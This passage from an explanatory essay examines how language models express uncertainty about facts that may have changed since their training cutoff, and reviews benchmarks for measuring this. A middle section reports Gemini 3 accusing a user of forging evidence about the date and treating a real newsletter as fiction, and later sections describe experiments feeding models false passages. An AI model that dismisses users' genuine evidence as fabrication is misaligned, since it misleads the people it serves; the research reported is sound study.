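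Google gives developers more limited advice. Its prompting guide for Gemini 3, from late 2025, suggested adding one line to remind the model of the current year and another to give its knowledge cutoff. These lines don't tell the model how to word any doubt. A year typed in by hand also becomes wrong on 1 January. Anthropic avoids this by having software fill in the date.

### Wordings for five cases

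The examples below again assume a cutoff in January 2026 and a question in August 2026. The painter and the football club are invented.

| Case | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| A permanent fact, well remembered | "France won the 1998 World Cup." |
| A stable fact, poorly remembered | "I think she was born in Ghent, but I'm not sure. Any good dictionary of painters would settle it, even an old one." |
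| A changeable fact, well remembered | "Keir Starmer was prime minister in January 2026, when my information ends. I don't know whether he still is, so check a current source." |
| Both doubts at once | "I have a faint memory of Petr Novák coaching the club in 2025, but the name may be wrong, and small clubs change coaches often. The club's website should show who coaches it now." |
| A scheduled change | "Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, the last one I know the result of. The next final was due on 19 July 2026, so check who won that." |

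The first answer gives no date except the year of the event. "As of January 2026, France won the 1998 World Cup" would suggest that the result could still change.

The answer about the painter's birthplace needs a hedge but no cutoff date, since the user doesn't need a recent source. The hedge goes next to the doubtful word so the reader can tell which part of the answer it covers.

An answer about the prime minister gives the date with the name, then says in a separate sentence that this may have changed. Without that second sentence, the past tense in "Keir Starmer was prime minister in January 2026" may suggest that he has since left, when the model has no information either way. "As of January 2026, Keir Starmer is prime minister" avoids that suggestion, but it reads oddly in August, and someone copying it could easily shorten it to "Keir Starmer is prime minister."

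The answer about the coach should state both doubts, but it only needs to suggest checking a current page, since that settles both. It gives only a year because the model doesn't remember the date more precisely. If the model's memory is much fainter, it should leave out the name, because a reader may remember "Petr Novák" and forget the hedge.

The wording for a scheduled change depends on the query date. Someone who asked about the world champions in June 2026 could get a plain answer: "Argentina, who won in 2022. The next final is on 19 July." By August, the title has presumably been contested again, so the same information supports a much weaker claim about the present, such as "Argentina won in 2022, and another final was due on 19 July 2026." The answer says "was due" because the model's training data includes the schedule but ended before the match, so it would not show a later postponement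 or cancellation.

None of these answers contains a percentage. A user who wants to update a saved answer later might want one, but the date and the kind of fact usually matter more. After a search, the date to give is the one for which the source supports the claim.

### Common faults

The most common mistake is to end every answer with a blanket disclaimer, such as "My information may be out of date." Suppose a user gets 100 answers with this disclaimer, and ten are outdated because the facts have changed since the cutoff. A user who takes the disclaimer seriously has to check all 100 to find the ten. If the disclaimer appeared only on the 25 answers most likely to be outdated, and nine of the ten were among them, the user could find those nine with 25 checks.

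A blanket disclaimer also implies that elapsed time is the reason for doubts that come from poor memory, such as the one about the painter's birthplace. GPT-4's frequent warnings in Zhang and Choi's 2023 test came close to doing this.

A missing date is harder to notice. Once someone pastes "The current chief executive is Maria Lind" into a report, readers can't tell what date "current" refers to. "As of my last update" is little better, because the reader has to know which model wrote it and look up its cutoff. The phrase can be ambiguous even within one conversation, since, as the Fable 5.1 prompt points out, users can switch models partway through, so earlier messages may correctly give a different cutoff. "As of January 2026" gives the date directly and uses no more words.

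System prompts can also contain undated claims that become false. In April 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.7 described that model as the "most advanced and intelligent" Claude, without giving a date. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which belongs to a tier it places above Opus. If someone had kept using the April prompt after that, the prompt rather than the model's training would have made Opus 4.7 misdescribe itself.

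The opposite fault is to give a date more precise than the model's training text supports. "As of 31 January 2026" implies that the text covers changes up to that day. If it covers company news well only until the end of October, it could be missing a change from the following three months. For the post with h = 0.25, this gap adds a chance of up to 6% that the answer is wrong, on top of any other memory error. The less precise "in autumn 2025" would be more accurate.

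Precise start dates cause a similar problem. Suppose a model is 95% sure who runs a company, 90% sure that the appointment was in 2019 and 40% sure that it was on 14 March. The sentence "She has been chief executive since 14 March 2019" can't be more than 40% likely to be right, even though the model is almost certain that she runs the company. "She became chief executive in 2019, I think" keeps the reliable part. Wikidata stores a precision with every date, so that a fact known only to the year doesn't turn into a claim about 1 January. A model has no such field, so it has to show the precision in its wording, by giving only as much of the date as it remembers.

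## When new evidence contradicts what the model remembers

Models often have information from the prompt as well as from memory. Users paste in documents, search tools return web pages, and people tell the model things that contradict what it learned in training. Hossain and colleagues studied a conflict between two names the model had stored from its training data. In the conflicts discussed here, one answer comes from the prompt and may be newer than anything in that data.

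Suppose a model remembers that Maria Lind runs a company, and a document names Jonas Berg instead. Leaving aside the chance that both names are wrong, there are three ways to read this:

- The memory was wrong: Berg already ran the company at the cutoff.
- The world changed: Lind ran the company at the cutoff, and Berg has taken over since.
- The new claim is false: Lind still runs the company.

A claim can be false because it is out of date, rather than because someone lied or made a mistake. If Berg was Lind's predecessor, the document may be old. The model's memory would then be newer than the document, and trusting the document would replace a current answer with an outdated one.

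### Weighing the three readings

Dates can rule out some explanations for a contradiction. A document from before the cutoff can't report a later change unless the company had announced it in advance. If the question is about who ran the company in 2023, a later change can't explain the contradiction either.

Where all three readings remain possible, Bayes' rule weighs them. Let m and S be the memory and persistence probabilities from earlier sections, and let r be the probability that a source of this quality names the right person. The weights are:

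- Memory wrong: (1 − m) × r
- World changed: m × (1 − S) × r
- Claim false: m × S × (1 − r)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives its probability. This assumes that a mistaken document is as likely to name Berg as a real appointment is.

Take the post with h = 0.25 and m = 0.98, two years after the cutoff, and a newspaper that is right 95% of the time. The weights are 0.019, 0.366 and 0.030, so the probability that the world changed is 0.366 / 0.415, or 88%. Other cases come out differently:

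| Conflict | Memory wrong | World changed | Claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (r = 0.95), two years after the cutoff | 5% | 88% | 7% |
| Newspaper (r = 0.95), one month after | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Official filing (r = 0.999), one month after | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Anonymous post (r = 0.5), two years after | 2% | 39% | 59% |
| Reference book (r = 0.95) on the painter's birthplace (m = 0.865) | 75% | 0% | 25% |

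The official filing makes it nearly certain who runs the company now, but it leaves the first two readings equally likely. The model would need the date of Berg's appointment or a source from around the cutoff to choose between them.

The plausibility of the particular change matters too. If the newspaper named a film star as the new chief executive, a hoax might be twenty times as likely as a real appointment to produce that name. In the first row, the probability that the claim is false would rise from 7% to 61%.

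### Revision and update

The first two readings correspond to two operations that Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished in 1991. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they define revision as taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and update as bringing a knowledge base up to date when the world it describes has changed, as when a company raises an employee's salary by 5%. The standard rules for revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, needed drastic changes to describe update.

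The same sentence can lead to different conclusions under the two operations. Suppose a model has accurate information that, at the cutoff, a firm had an office in Oslo or Bergen, but not both. It then receives the sentence "The firm has an office in Oslo."

Under revision, the sentence is further evidence about the situation the model already had some information about. It rules out an office in Bergen, so the firm must have one in Oslo.

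Under update, the sentence reports the result of a possible change. The method, which Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, restate, takes each situation that was possible before and asks what would most plausibly follow from it if the sentence is now true:

| Offices at the cutoff | Most plausible situation now |
|---|---|
| Oslo only | Oslo only |
| Bergen only | Oslo and Bergen |

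In the first row the sentence was already true, so nothing changes. In the second, the firm opened an Oslo office, and nothing suggests that it closed the one in Bergen. Under update, we therefore conclude that the firm has an Oslo office and may or may not have one in Bergen.

Revision also implies that the firm was in Oslo at the cutoff, while update adds no information about where it was then.

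The choice also affects related beliefs, as McDermott pointed out. Suppose the model with a January 2026 cutoff reads in August that Andy Burnham is prime minister:

| What the model remembers | If its memory was wrong (revision) | If the world changed (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer was prime minister in January | False | Still true |
| Starmer is prime minister now | False | False |
| Starmer's ministers were in office in January | In doubt | Still true |
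| The same ministers are in office now | In doubt | In doubt |

A model that revised here would be right about the present but wrong about the past. The opposite mistake also gives it a false account of the past. If the model had misremembered Ed Miliband as prime minister in January and then updated on an article naming Burnham, it would wrongly conclude that Miliband had left office.

Update can't repair contradictory beliefs, because it changes nothing when the existing beliefs already imply the new sentence, and contradictory beliefs imply every sentence. In the Oslo example, it also leaves beliefs about the past unchanged, although an Oslo office seen a week after the cutoff was probably there before the cutoff too. Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern, in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), argued that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on several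 strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

Both operations also accept the new sentence, so neither allows for it being false. Later work relaxes this. In the "credibility-limited" update that Aravanis and Koutras build on, only some situations can credibly follow each starting situation. If the new sentence is true in none of them, one version keeps the starting situation.

Their own version can accept part of a report. If someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup is broken, the robot may still be able to move it. Similarly, a model could accept from an article that Burnham is prime minister but reject its claim that he abolished income tax on his first day.

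### Why Gemini 3 disputed the year

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. The model kept denying that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he gave it articles, images and Wikipedia entries from that year, it called them AI-generated, listed the "dead giveaways", and pointed to small details in image search thumbnails as signs of forgery.

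Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked things up and accepted the date. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished.

Gemini chose the third reading, that the new claim was false. It should have chosen the second, that the world had changed, because the public always uses a model some time after its training cutoff. TechCrunch reported that Gemini's pretraining data ended in 2024, which made the mistake more likely. If a model assumes that no time has passed since its cutoff, it rules out the second reading, and every report of a later event looks false.

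Before the cutoff, any training text about the events of November 2025 had to be a forecast, fiction or a mistake, because no genuine report could exist yet. A model could learn to treat such text as unreal, and that rule would have been correct throughout training.

More documents also helped less than expected, because they all came from Karpathy. If he was forging evidence, he could forge ten articles as easily as one, so the articles weren't independent evidence. The search results came from a source he didn't control, which may be why they worked when his articles hadn't.

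This was one conversation, and Karpathy thought he had an early version with an outdated system prompt. But a correct date didn't always help. The release version's prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025 when Alice Blair used it to edit a nonfiction newsletter. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair reports that, according to its summarized reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025. This didn't show in the edits it returned.

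Search didn't always settle the matter either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 test in which Gemini 3 was asked who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but when search results mentioned JD Vance as vice president, it wrote in its reasoning, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." In these tests, it nearly always reached a reasonable answer by treating the present as a hypothetical. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has accepted the date, as with models that state one year but use tenses that imply another.

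Gemini 2.5, an earlier model, had made a milder version of the mistake. A user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that its reasoning had attributed 2025 dates to a faulty computer clock.

Blair suspects that Gemini in particular is suspicious of new evidence because Google trained it too heavily on tests, so it treats ordinary requests as tests too. A commenter on the February post suggested that training it to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents had caused this. Neither has tested their explanation. Some suspicion is useful because people do show models forged documents, but the amount should depend on the source and on how likely the reported change is.

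### A notice about events after training

A developer can tell a model in advance about a change that it might otherwise dispute. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes such a notice about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

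Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so the notice says that these events came after its training data and that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". If a user asks, Claude should confirm what happened. The notice adds that the situation may have changed since, so Claude should search for newer information if it can and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website.

Willison (2026) quoted the notice on 9 August and described its purpose as preventing wrong answers about the export controls. Without it, a user's claim that the government had made Anthropic withdraw its best models could easily sound invented. The notice includes the dates, a source to cite, and an instruction for Claude to use the second reading here.

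For other later events, the prompt's general rule is to neither confirm nor deny them, which leaves the second and third readings open until a search can show which is right. Following that rule would have been a better response to Karpathy than calling his articles fake.

The notice is undated, though. The latest event it mentions is from 1 July, and Anthropic was still using the same wording in the prompt of 9 November. Claude can tell that the notice is no older than July but not whether someone checked it last week. Adding a date would fix this, provided Anthropic had checked the facts on that date.

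A notice like this also has to come through a channel the model can trust, because a user could write a fake one. In its prompt, Anthropic warns Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, even if the text is presented as coming from Anthropic.

### Experiments with outdated and false text

To find out whether models distinguish outdated documents from false ones, researchers have to build the two kinds separately, as *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) does. It creates factual conflicts by replacing the answer with another of the same type, such as one city with another, and temporal conflicts by adding time stamps to imitate outdated text. It also creates a third kind of conflict by changing the description of the subject, so that a name could refer to someone else.

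ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, had already compared such conflicts. As *MillStone* (2025) summarizes the results, models were more sensitive to conflicts about time or meaning than to plain misinformation. They were also generally highly receptive to outside evidence, and larger models were more susceptible to conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. A time stamp can therefore change how a model treats a claim, but greater sensitivity doesn't mean the model recognized the text as outdated.

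Another test is whether models accept a new answer more readily when the fact can change. In part of their reproduction study, Dey and colleagues gave models realistic Wikipedia-style passages with an altered answer. On the MuLan facts, Llama-2 Chat adopted the altered answer for 80% of changeable facts and 70% of fixed facts with a single answer. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and a model that accepts false answers for 70% of fixed facts isn't making much use of the distinction.

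*Task Matters* (2025) found that models kept to their memory more when a conflicting passage was less plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting text.

The most detailed recent experiment, *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), compares false passages with true ones, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. About half the events happened between January 2020 and April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The rest happened between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage that supported the right answer, one that supported a false answer and one that left the question open.

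The researchers compared two main prompts. The baseline told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they disagreed. The other, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer:

| Model | Before cutoff, baseline | Before cutoff, Verify | After cutoff, baseline | After cutoff, Verify |
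|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

Asking the models to check the passage (the Verify prompt) made them more likely to accept false claims about events before their cutoffs. On questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage, it adopted the false answer 60 percentage points more often with Verify. The prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more.

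The likely reason is that Verify told models to check whether the passage was relevant and consistent and then answer from it, and a well-written forgery passes that check. The passages also had no named source, so the models couldn't judge who had published them. In a comparison on 902 of the later questions, telling models to prioritize the passage without checking it raised adoption in all five models tested, from 82.3% to 97.3% for o4-mini.

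High adoption after the cutoff is less surprising because the models could answer only 1 to 10% of those questions without a passage, so they usually had no memory for the passage to contradict. *RealFactBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in fact-checking, where models performed much worse on claims from after 2025 than on those from before 2024.

Another prompt worked much better for the earlier events. It included a warning that the passage might be misleading and an instruction to put the model's own knowledge first. Under Verify, GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with false ones, and the new prompt restored 546 of them. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model. On the 902 questions about later events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

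But Lai and Huang didn't test the case that matters most for change uncertainty, in which a model remembers an answer that was right at the cutoff and then reads a true report that the answer has since changed. Their earlier questions are about dated events, such as whom Joe Biden chose as health secretary in December 2020, so their answers can't change. Their later questions mostly concern events the models had never learned about.

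In that case, a prompt that puts memory first could lead a model to keep naming Starmer even when it has been given an accurate article about Burnham. A better instruction would give memory more weight for events well before the cutoff, and a recent page from a good source more weight for anything that may have changed since.

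## Testing whether a model separates the two uncertainties

A test of change uncertainty needs questions whose answers changed after the model's cutoff, mixed with similar questions whose answers could have changed but didn't. It also needs the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, because a right or wrong answer doesn't show how uncertain the model was or what it was uncertain about. Most benchmarks of questions about time lack at least one of these.

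### What the existing benchmarks can show

TempLAMA and TimeQA, both from 2021, state a date in the question and test a model's recall of the answer for that date. For TempLAMA, Dhingra and colleagues took facts that had started or ended after 2010 from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. They chose nine kinds of relation in which answers often changed and wrote a sentence with a blank for each. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for…" has the answer Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. Writing one query per year produced 50,310 queries over 11 years. According to *ViAdminShift*, TimeQA has about 20,000 questions per version, made from templates and from Wikidata facts that crowd workers had checked.

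If the date in the question comes before the training cutoff, every wrong answer is a memory error. Dhingra and colleagues also tested a model on dates after its cutoff, using the last two years of TempLAMA. They trained the model on news from 2010 to 2018, and its answers scored 28.1 out of 100 for those years but 19.8 for 2019 and 2020. Some of that drop must come from answers that had changed, but the model did badly even on the years it had trained on, so we can't tell from the scores how much.

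Newer benchmarks of this kind mainly add scale or stricter grading. TDBench (2026) generates its questions from databases with dated entries, and TimeStress (2025), discussed earlier, checks each fact against dozens of right and wrong dates.

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) starts from questions that people ask without giving a date. It found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard set of real search queries, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. Crowd workers then supplied other dates and places with the matching answers, which let Zhang and Choi grade the same questions against answers from 2018 and 2021. However, newer models such as GPT-4 may already have learned the 2021 answers.

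WikiRecentChanges (2026) is a close successor. According to *ViAdminShift*, it pairs about 2,400 facts that changed in Wikidata during 2025 with 2,381 that stayed the same. Without the unchanged facts, a model that expected everything to change would look well informed. Adding the current date and the model's cutoff before the question mostly brought small gains.

Other benchmarks test models on new events. According to *Time Present and Time Past*, StreamingQA (2022) covers fourteen years of dated news and compares models that answer from memory with models that look things up. RealTime QA, also from 2022, consisted of 30 new questions a week. *OKBench* (2025) generates its questions automatically. They should be answerable from one day's news but not from earlier knowledge, which excludes trivia such as Albert Einstein's birthday.

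The largest recent test of this kind is by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Four of the chatbots answered 90 to 96% correctly with web search on. The researchers estimate that the best systems on earlier real-time benchmarks had reached about 70 to 80%.

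That is an improvement in search, but it has little to do with uncertainty about whether a fact has changed, because a question about a new event has no older answer to go out of date.

FreshQA, first published in 2023, comes closest to what users ask. It has 600 questions written by people on mixed topics, and its maintainers regularly update the answers, which would otherwise go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* checked the stored answers to time-sensitive questions in five older benchmarks against the web in July 2025. It found that 24% were out of date in Natural Questions and 64% in BoolQ, both from 2019. SelfAware, from 2023, still listed China as the most populous country.

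Instead of storing answers, RT-QA (2026) pairs each of its 320 Chinese questions with a program that fetches the current answer from a live website. But the refreshed label contains only the latest answer, so if a model names someone else as the holder of a post, we can't tell from the label whether that person ever held it.

### Questions with permanent answers

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from October 2024, avoids aging labels by including only questions with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. That is sensible for a benchmark people will use for years, but it makes the persistence probability 1 for every question, so the combined confidence mS is just m.

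Hu and colleagues note that leading models get about half of SimpleQA right, and that every model in the original study was more confident than its accuracy justified. This is overconfidence about memory, and we can't infer from it how a model handles elapsed time.

SimpleQA scores can't show whether a model allows for changes since its cutoff. Suppose two models with identical, perfectly calibrated SimpleQA results are asked who holds a post with h = 0.25, two years after their cutoff. Both are 95% confident about who held it at the cutoff. If one reports 95% while the other allows for a possible change and reports 0.95 × 0.61 = 58%, the first is badly overconfident about the present.

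A tester could still use SimpleQA to detect the opposite fault by asking the same questions twice, the second time with the date in the prompt moved forward by two years. The model's confidence in permanent facts should stay the same. If it falls, the model is lowering its confidence as time passes regardless of whether a fact can change.

### Why accuracy on current questions isn't enough

Two models could each get 60 of 100 questions about current officeholders right. Model A recalls 80 of the names that were correct at its training cutoff, but 20 of those people have since left office. Model B has a later cutoff and recalls only 62, two of whom have left. If both were trained on text up to today and their recall stayed the same, A would get 80 right and B only 62. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that A would improve mainly from newer text and B mainly from better recall.

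It helps to separate outdated answers from other wrong answers. In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models about 130 facts, such as who led a country or which club an athlete played for. They compared each answer with Wikidata's list of present and past values on 18 December 2023. GPT-4 gave the current value for 80% of the facts, an outdated one for 13% and something not on the list for 7%. The figures for GPT-2, from 2019, were 26%, 42% and 32%.

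The "outdated" group still mixes memory errors with stale answers, because DyKnow doesn't distinguish people who left before a model's cutoff from those who left after it. The scoring is also generous, since a fact counts as correct if any of three wordings gets the right answer.

Elbadry and colleagues built their own dataset partly because earlier ones lacked the complete lists of officeholders needed to make this distinction. But sorting a model's errors, even perfectly, doesn't measure its uncertainty.

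### Asking for two forecasts

No published benchmark appears to ask for both uncertainties and grade each one. Such a test would be fairly simple:

1. Choose facts with a complete dated history, including some that changed after the model's cutoff and some of the same kinds that didn't.
2. Give the model its cutoff and the query date, and turn search off.
3. Ask for the answer as of the cutoff, and for the probability that this answer is right for that date. This is the memory forecast.
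4. Ask how likely it is that the answer, if it was right at the cutoff, is still right at the query date. This is the persistence forecast, and 1 minus it is the chance of a change since.
5. Look up both dates in the history and score each forecast separately.

The Brier score suits the last step. It is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", so lower is better. It also rewards honesty. If an event has probability p and the model forecasts q, the expected score is

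p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model gets its best expected score by setting q equal to p.

In this example, both models correctly recalled the original fact, but it has since changed, so the memory outcome is 1 and the persistence outcome is 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory forecast | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Memory score | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | (1 − 0.54)² = 0.21 |
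| Persistence forecast | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Persistence score | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 | (0 − 1.0)² = 1.00 |
| Combined forecast | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Combined score | (0 − 0.54)² = 0.29 | (0 − 0.54)² = 0.29 |

A test of overall confidence can't distinguish these models. Model A had very high, justified confidence in the fact it remembered and assigned a 40% probability to that fact having since changed. Model B had too little confidence in a memory that was correct and assigned no probability to the change that happened.

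The difference between A's and B's scores is reliable only over many questions, though. If the fact in this one had stayed the same, B would have scored a perfect 0 for persistence and A would have scored 0.16. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, A's average scores will approach 0.09 for memory and 0.24 for persistence, and B's will approach 0.22 and 0.40. Both combined scores will approach 0.25.

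If a model wrongly answers that Ed Miliband was prime minister in January 2026, it makes no sense to ask whether he still is, so the persistence forecast counts only when the remembered answer was right. This gives models with poor memories one advantage, because their persistence scores come mainly from well-known posts. The tester should therefore compare models on the questions that all of them remembered correctly. Alternatively, the tester can ask for the probability that the post has changed hands since the cutoff. The tester can score that forecast on every question, although a model that has the wrong holder in mind may also be wrong about when the next change is due.

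The scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If 75% of the facts in the test stayed the same, a program that answered "0.75" every time would get a persistence score of 0.19 without any knowledge of the facts. Zhang and Choi's uniform discount showed how well such a crude method can do. A better baseline is a forecast from each post's past rate of change, like the volatility baseline that Elbadry and colleagues used. If a model can't beat that forecast, its score isn't evidence of any knowledge about the particular post.

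Two further checks don't need any answer history. If the tester changes only the query date, the memory forecast should stay the same while the persistence forecast changes, much more for governors than for capitals. If the tester replaces a famous company with an obscure one of the same kind, the memory forecast should fall while the persistence forecast changes much less. If both forecasts move together in both checks, the model is probably basing them on a single general level of doubt.

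### How the test can go wrong

A question's wording can reveal its answer, so Elbadry and colleagues had to leave out questions about years before the cutoff. For the same reason, all questions in the two-forecast test should use the same two dates.

Mentioning the event in a question distorts the test more than adding a date does. *ViAdminShift* includes questions about which province a Vietnamese ward belongs to after the 2025 reform, which merged many provinces. Three models that didn't seem to know about the reform answered none of the plain questions correctly. They got 1 to 8% right when only a date was added in front of the question, and 19 to 43% when the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing a plausible neighboring province.

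Adding a date to the prompt made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assign some wards to a neighboring province even though those wards had not changed province. Their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 18 to 21 points. The models seem to have treated the date as a hint that something had changed. If the test had included only wards that changed province, this would have looked like better knowledge of the reform.

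A date in the question can also help a model recall the newer answer, so a memory forecast for "as of January 2026" measures memory under favorable conditions. It would be worth asking the question without a date too.

If a model's cutoff is uncertain, some memory errors can't be told apart from stale answers. With a cutoff uncertain by six months and posts that have h = 0.25, about 12% of the posts will get a new holder in that window. When the model gives the old holder's name for one of those posts, nobody can tell which kind of error it made.

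One remedy is to leave those months out. *FinCutBench* uses each model's accuracy on monthly questions to estimate the last month before accuracy starts to fall and the first month at which it reaches its low level. A tester could drop every fact that changed between those two months. This would remove some of the most changeable posts, so the baseline would have to use the same reduced set.

Gaps in the answer history cause two kinds of error. If Wikidata lacks a recent handover, the test treats the fact as unchanged and penalizes a model that predicted the change. If it lacks a former chairperson, the test counts a stale answer as an invented one. Looking up current answers automatically doesn't fully solve this. *When Benchmarks Age* reports a manual check of 105 cases, in which its software's answers matched the evidence the software had found about 90% of the time. If one label in ten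 were wrong, a model that knew every outcome for certain would still get a Brier score of 0.10, more than half of the 0.19 that a constant forecast gets in the example above.

*ViAdminShift* has a good record of how wards changed, at least for one event, and few other kinds of fact have records like it. It uses an official table of which old wards went into which new ones, and a second, independently built table agrees with it on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs.

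Elections pose a statistical problem. A change of government can replace twenty ministers in a day, so twenty questions about ministers are close to a single test of whether the model foresaw the result. If the questions come in groups of k and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the number of independent questions is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a test has 200 questions about ministers, twenty for each of ten governments, and results on questions about the same government have a correlation of 0.8, the design-effect formula gives an effective sample size of about 12. Treating the 200 questions as independent would make chance differences between models look real.

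The Vietnamese reform is an extreme case, because all the old wards in a merged province now belong to the same new province. When a model gave a particular answer for none of 80 wards, the researchers calculated that the true rate of that answer could still be as high as 14%, because the wards came from only 24 provinces. With 80 independent wards, the upper limit would be under 5%. After the researchers accounted for the grouping, ten apparent effects were no longer statistically supported, and 18 more failed an additional test.

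The tester has to confirm that search is off, because otherwise the memory forecast won't measure memory. In a comparison by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy on the news questions was 89 to 97% with search and 51 to 61% without it.

The lower figures are surprisingly high for events after the models' cutoffs, since blind guessing among five options would give 20%. Some answers must have been easier to guess than five options should allow. Asking for a written answer instead of a choice reduces this problem. When Suzgun and colleagues did this with one day's questions, with search on, scores fell by 16 to 17% on average.

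Commercial services may also add information without the tester's knowledge. *ViAdminShift* reports that GPT-5.5, accessed through a reseller, had the current date in all seven checks, although the researchers hadn't supplied it. Several models also kept reasoning after the researchers had asked for reasoning to be turned off.

Some testers will want to turn search on to see whether it reduces the right kind of uncertainty. For a question about a past date, limiting the search engine to pages from before that date isn't enough. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that later information still leaks in through articles that publishers have updated and even through the ranking of results, so it uses fixed monthly collections of news instead.

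The dates attached to the documents need the same care. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five open models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. Each version came with the time of its last edit and a supposed collection date. The question asked about a date after both edits, so the newer version was the one to use.

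In one condition, the newer version's collection date was the date in the question, and the older version's was the day after. Swapping only these two collection dates lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points. In a smaller test, accuracy fell almost as much even when the models were told not to choose by collection date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages, so this may be mostly a weakness of smaller models. Still, errors caused by a carelessly assigned document date could easily look like a failure to judge whether a fact had changed.

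### Following one model as it ages

To see whether change uncertainty grows as it should, one would test the same model repeatedly, whereas most benchmarks test many models once. The model's weights don't change, so its memory forecasts should stay the same. For posts with h = 0.25, the average persistence forecast should fall from about 0.88 six months after the cutoff to 0.61 after two years. If the memory forecasts fall instead while the persistence forecasts stay near 1, the model behaves like Model B in the scoring example, even if its overall confidence is perfectly calibrated throughout.

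In an early experiment of this kind, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2021) trained a small language model on text up to September 2017 and measured how well it predicted text from each month of 2018 and 2019. Some months contain longer and harder documents, so comparing the model's raw scores across months would have been misleading. They therefore trained a control model on the same amount of text, including some from the test months, and tracked the difference between the two models' scores.

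The older model's perplexity was 6 to 16% higher than the control's, depending on the collection, and the gap widened over time. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Perplexity covers all the words in a text rather than confidence in particular facts, but a two-forecast test needs the same kind of control because an election month will produce more changes than a quiet one. A bad score in that month doesn't mean the model's judgment has got worse.

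*FinCutBench* is designed to track models over time. It adds 200 financial questions for each month, with the same mix of topics and sources, and its 9,000 questions cover January 2023 to September 2026. It compares different models' answers to the same questions to check whether some months are harder. But each question is about something new in its month, so the benchmark shows where a model's knowledge ends rather than whether the model expects older answers to go out of date.

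A tester can get a first result without waiting two years by taking a model with a cutoff in mid-2024, giving it a series of later dates in the prompt, and grading its persistence forecasts against what had happened by each date. An open model is best for this because the tester can keep a copy, whereas a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. The results for different dates aren't independent, because a post that has changed hands after one year will normally still count as changed after two.

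### What developers report

Developers rarely publish even a single measure of calibration with a new model. In a November 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues surveyed the reports that accompanied major models after GPT-4, whose report included calibration curves. Their list has 26 entries from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and none of the reports contains a calibration metric. Some give accuracy on SimpleQA without comparing it with the model's confidence.

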